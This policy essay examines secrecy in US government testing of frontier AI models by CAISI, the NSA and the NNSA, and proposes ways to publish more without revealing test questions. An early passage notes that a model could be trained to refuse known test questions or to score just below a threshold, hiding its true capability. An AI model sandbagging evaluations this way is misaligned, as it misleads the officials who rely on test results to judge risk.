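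Secret questions also stay useful for longer. Developers train models on text from the web, so a published test can end up in the next model's training data. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 40% of the questions and has memorised the answers to half of the rest. It will score 70%, and officials will overestimate what it can do. They can also underestimate a model, because a developer that knows the questions can train it to refuse them. The score then falls to zero, even if the model would still answer a new question on the same subject.

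Testers could avoid this by writing new questions for each model. But few people are qualified to write them, and officials would find it harder to tell whether a higher score came from a more capable model or from easier questions.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the secrecy around the NSA's cyber benchmark but accepts one reason for it. If the benchmark is classified, adversaries can't use it to work out which exploits (ways of using software flaws to break in) the government can detect. A foreign intelligence service that had the test could look for techniques missing from it, or train a model to score just below the threshold.

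Developers may also cooperate more freely with a tester that keeps secrets. They might stop giving models with reduced safeguards to CAISI if a public report were likely to describe what those models could do.

Reports that look harmless individually can be revealing together, and AI makes them easier to combine. The Pentagon used this argument in 2026 after its weapons-testing office took all its public reports offline. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites a Defense Department official who feared that foreign adversaries would use AI to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see the reports, though some had been public for years and the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online.

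Critics suspected another motive, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget. The official's fear may be genuine, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because an agency that simply wanted less scrutiny could give the same reason.

### What outsiders cannot check

A secret test can be weak without anyone outside noticing. Suppose a model gives a dangerously useful answer in 5% of attempts. If the testers make 20 independent attempts, the chance that they see no such answer is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they make 200, it is less than 0.01%. A reader told only that specialists found no cause for concern could not tell which test they had run.

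The scoring method could also hide a danger. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, explains in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that earlier methods looked only at an agent's final result, such as a correctly booked flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way. In a weapons test, a model might fail to produce a workable plan but solve the hardest step in it, and a tester who marked only the finished plan would record a failure.

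Outsiders also can't compare developers. According to Shen, the leading American models in the Kimi K3 study were unnamed. Readers learn that the Chinese model scored well below the average of these models, but not whether one of them is much more dangerous than the others. If there were three, for example, an average of 76.2% could mean that all scored about 76%, or that they scored 95%, 90% and 43.6%.

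A company's claim that the government has tested its model is just as hard to check. CBS News reports that the framework the White House finished in August doesn't require companies or the administration to release results or say who took part. Altman called the review of Astra "productive", which doesn't reveal whether the reviewers finished, what they found or whether OpenAI changed the model afterwards. A company that had submitted only an early version could truthfully say that the government had reviewed its model, and one that had submitted nothing wouldn't have to say so.

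The companies may lose customers because of this uncertainty. The five senators, all Democrats, warned in August that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" US process could suddenly cut off American ones. They were writing about limits on access, such as the administration's order that Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Customers would have the same worry if officials based such limits on secret test results. Hickok says that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

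### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Amrith Ramkumar reported this in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June (also in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). His unnamed sources said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those officials, and that the halt would last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. The White House had also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

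Ramkumar's sources described a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and they were upset with Cairncross for seeking more influence. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, defended the agency and wanted it to have more resources. That support could reflect either CAISI's competence or a preference for a civilian agency over a spy agency. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together, but the statement quoted in the article neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

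CAISI did publish some results after that. NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) followed six days later. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt. Ro Khanna (2026) pointed out in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of them where appropriate. Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, so even the permitted evaluations may have become narrower.

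In November AP reported that the unit, by then under its new name, "has stopped publishing its research". That is not true of the whole period since June, because the unit published two assessments in July, but it may be true of the autumn.

What the public lost is hard to measure. The published evaluations that Budd cited when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" all concern Chinese models, and the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public results on American ones. But CAISI, as a civilian agency, could share its findings with the public and other researchers, and analysts told Ramkumar that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

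CAISI has also become easier to put under pressure. Its director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the US system for vetting models has little influence on real outcomes. Some people who spoke to AP thought closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, while others feared officials might alter or mute its findings.

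On 19 August the Commerce Department weakened one protection against interference with CAISI's results. Its new scientific integrity policy drops commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The policy also leaves out independent review of facilities and methods. Wyden's letter (2026) names NIST, CAISI's parent, among the department's bodies that need protection from political pressure. Both letters are mainly about official statistics, and AP's article describes a fear of interference with CAISI's results but no actual case.

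On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but the White House could still keep CAISI's reports secret unless Congress also required publication. Even then, an agency might not comply, as the Pentagon showed when it removed its weapons reports.

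### The NSA as author, examiner and customer

The halt shifted attention to the NSA and its classified cyber benchmark. Hickok objects that Executive Order 14409 does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO) no role and provides no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* adds that the order does not require an outside red team to review the work and gives developers no procedure for challenging a decision.

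Some of these omissions matter less than they seem to, because Congress can demand a briefing and the GAO can open an audit even if the order doesn't mention either. Freedom of information law still applies, although its exemption for classified information would probably cover most of what Hickok wants to see. But without a reporting requirement in the order, someone outside the NSA has to know enough to ask. A required yearly summary would make the agency report even when no one asked.

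Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October, argues that because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside party with the necessary expertise can catch a mistake. If the NSA set the threshold too high, for example, it would find few covered models, and the low number might look like good news. Budd points out that the director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, which further limits how many people could notice a mistake.

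The NSA is also a customer, since it already uses Anthropic's Mythos, and this could bias its judgement in either direction. If it comes to depend on the model, it might avoid a finding that would damage Anthropic. But the NSA also searches foreign networks for weaknesses. Wider release of a powerful model would help others find and fix those weaknesses, so the agency might prefer the model to stay restricted.

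Another difficulty is that the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Hickok recalls that Hegseth boasted online of having thrown Anthropic out "forever". The NSA's director may now have to judge Anthropic's models alongside its competitors'. No public evidence shows that customer ties or the dispute have affected a result, but a company would find it hard to prove unfair treatment when the criteria are secret.

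Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are non-governmental institutions that work mainly for a sponsoring agency under long-term agreements. Her examples include centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their agreements restrict outside work. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies approve them. She admits that another layer of review would take time and money but thinks this manageable.

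The centres are less independent of the government than of the developers, which weakens this plan. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies responsible for the benchmark as an advantage, but her main complaint is that nobody outside those agencies checks the agencies' work. An assessor that relies on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to tell part of that department that its test is poor.

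Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are research centres of the same legal type, but the Department of Energy sponsors them. Their main funding therefore comes from a different department from the NSA's, which would help if they were checking the NSA. Livermore also has relevant experience from its work on testing AI models for the energy sector.

For nuclear tests, the same status would be a drawback. The NNSA supervises the three laboratories and runs the tests they would have to criticise. Some laboratory scientists may have written the questions. Los Alamos also works closely with OpenAI, so it might not look independent of that company. A centre sponsored by another department would be freer to object, but few of its staff could judge whether a nuclear question was good.

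### Who is able to look at secret tests

Congress has the broadest access. Its members do not go through the usual clearance process, and committees can hear classified evidence in closed session. But oversight is split among committees, so a committee that knows about one agency's results might never see another's. The armed services committees oversee the NNSA, the intelligence committees oversee much of the NSA's work, and the science and commerce committees deal with CAISI.

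So far lawmakers have mostly asked questions in public. Budd wrote to the White House in June, the five senators wrote in early August, and Khanna wrote to Commerce ten days later. One of the five, Mark Warner, is the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which suggests that even a member with unusual access either lacked an answer or wanted one he could discuss openly. None of the letters indicates that a committee has read a classified evaluation or questioned the testers about their methods, though a committee could have done so privately.

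Democrats will be able to do more from January 2027, because a majority can call hearings and issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues list oversight topics that include chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and government surveillance with AI tools, but not classified model testing. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. A caucus has no subpoena power, so it would depend on agencies and companies to cooperate voluntarily.

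Inspectors general work inside the executive branch. The Department of Energy's inspector general can examine the NNSA, and the NSA and the Commerce Department each have their own. They can read secret records and interview staff, so they are better placed than a committee to find out whether a test took place as described. But the president can remove them, and they usually audit an agency against its written duties. An auditor could once have checked whether the NNSA met the deadlines in NSM-25, but there is much less in the published orders now in force to check the work against.

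It is unclear whether any inspector general has examined AI model testing. AP and CBS News articles on the secrecy around the testing don't mention an audit, but they focus on the White House, so the omission is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, may be better suited to judging the design of a test. It has staff with security clearances and often publishes unclassified versions of its secret reports. A committee could ask it to compare how the NNSA, the NSA and CAISI choose their questions, record failures and set pass marks. Intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO audits, so the NNSA might be an easier place to start than the NSA. Hickok's criticism shows only that the new order gives the GAO no role. It is unclear whether the GAO has examined classified model testing in some other way.

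Outside panels of cleared experts could judge the science, including whether the secret questions are any good, which an auditor could not. One such panel, JASON, is made up largely of academic scientists and has advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades. But an agency normally chooses what to ask such a panel and whether to publish the answer. It is also unclear whether JASON or a similar group has reviewed AI model testing. The White House told AP that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The part of the statement AP quotes does not mention access to classified results.

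The companies have been promoting private evaluation firms. AP notes that developers can limit these firms' access or stop using them. The firms can test a model for many dangers, but without clearances they cannot check the NNSA's questions or findings.

### Publishing more without giving away the questions

The simplest remedy is an unclassified summary with a secret annex, and members of Congress already ask for answers in this form. In their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), the five senators requested "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary". For a model test, the public summary could give the model version, the dates, the field, whether the testers had a version without safeguards, and how many hours they spent. These details would be of little use to a weapons builder, but they would let readers check a company's claim that its model had been tested,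 and they would fill the first three columns of the table.

The result is harder to publish, because withholding a verdict can itself reveal that it was bad. An agency could instead report yearly totals, for instance that it tested 12 models and three needed new safeguards. The totals alone would not identify those three. This works only if the agency tests models from many companies. Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have had its models tested by the NNSA, so totals from nuclear testing might conceal very little.

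A summary also has to be honest, and the agency that ran the test would write it. Releasing the method without the questions would give outsiders something to examine. CAISI (2026) did much of this in its 21-page report on GLM-5.2. It separated its own evaluations from the developer's reported results, showed margins of error and explained its methods in appendices. It also defined its capability scale, on which 400 more points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1 to 1, and 400 more points would raise its odds to 10 to 1, so it would solve about 91% of them.

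The NNSA could publish how many questions it used to test an AI model's nuclear knowledge, who wrote them, whether two experts marked each answer separately and how often they disagreed. A statistician without a clearance could then tell whether the test was large enough and the marking consistent. Outsiders still could not tell whether the questions covered the right subjects. The agency might reasonably withhold even the number of questions on each subject, because that would hint at which subjects it considers important.

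Having a second cleared team repeat the test would address this problem. The team would get the same version of the model but write its own questions, without seeing the first team's results. Comparing the two lists of findings would give an estimate of how much both teams missed.

Suppose the first team finds 20 kinds of dangerous answer and the second finds 15, ten of which are also on the first team's list. The second team has found half of what the first team found, so it probably finds about half of all the kinds that exist. Its 15 findings would then be half of a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. If only three findings overlapped, the same reasoning would give a total of (20 × 15) / 3 = 100, with about 68 undiscovered. An agency could publish these counts without describing any of the answers.

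The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all the dangerous answers are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Specialists with the same training will tend to find the same obvious problems, so their findings will overlap too much and the estimate of what remains will be too low. Teams from different laboratories would therefore be better. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's assessments of warheads, and could do the same for each other's tests of AI models. British specialists might be even more independent, if the agreements on sharing nuclear secrets allowed them to take part.

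Repeating every test would roughly double the demand for already scarce staff, and a developer might object to the longer wait. The NNSA could instead repeat one test in five, chosen at random after the first team had finished, so that no team would know in advance which of its tests another team would check.
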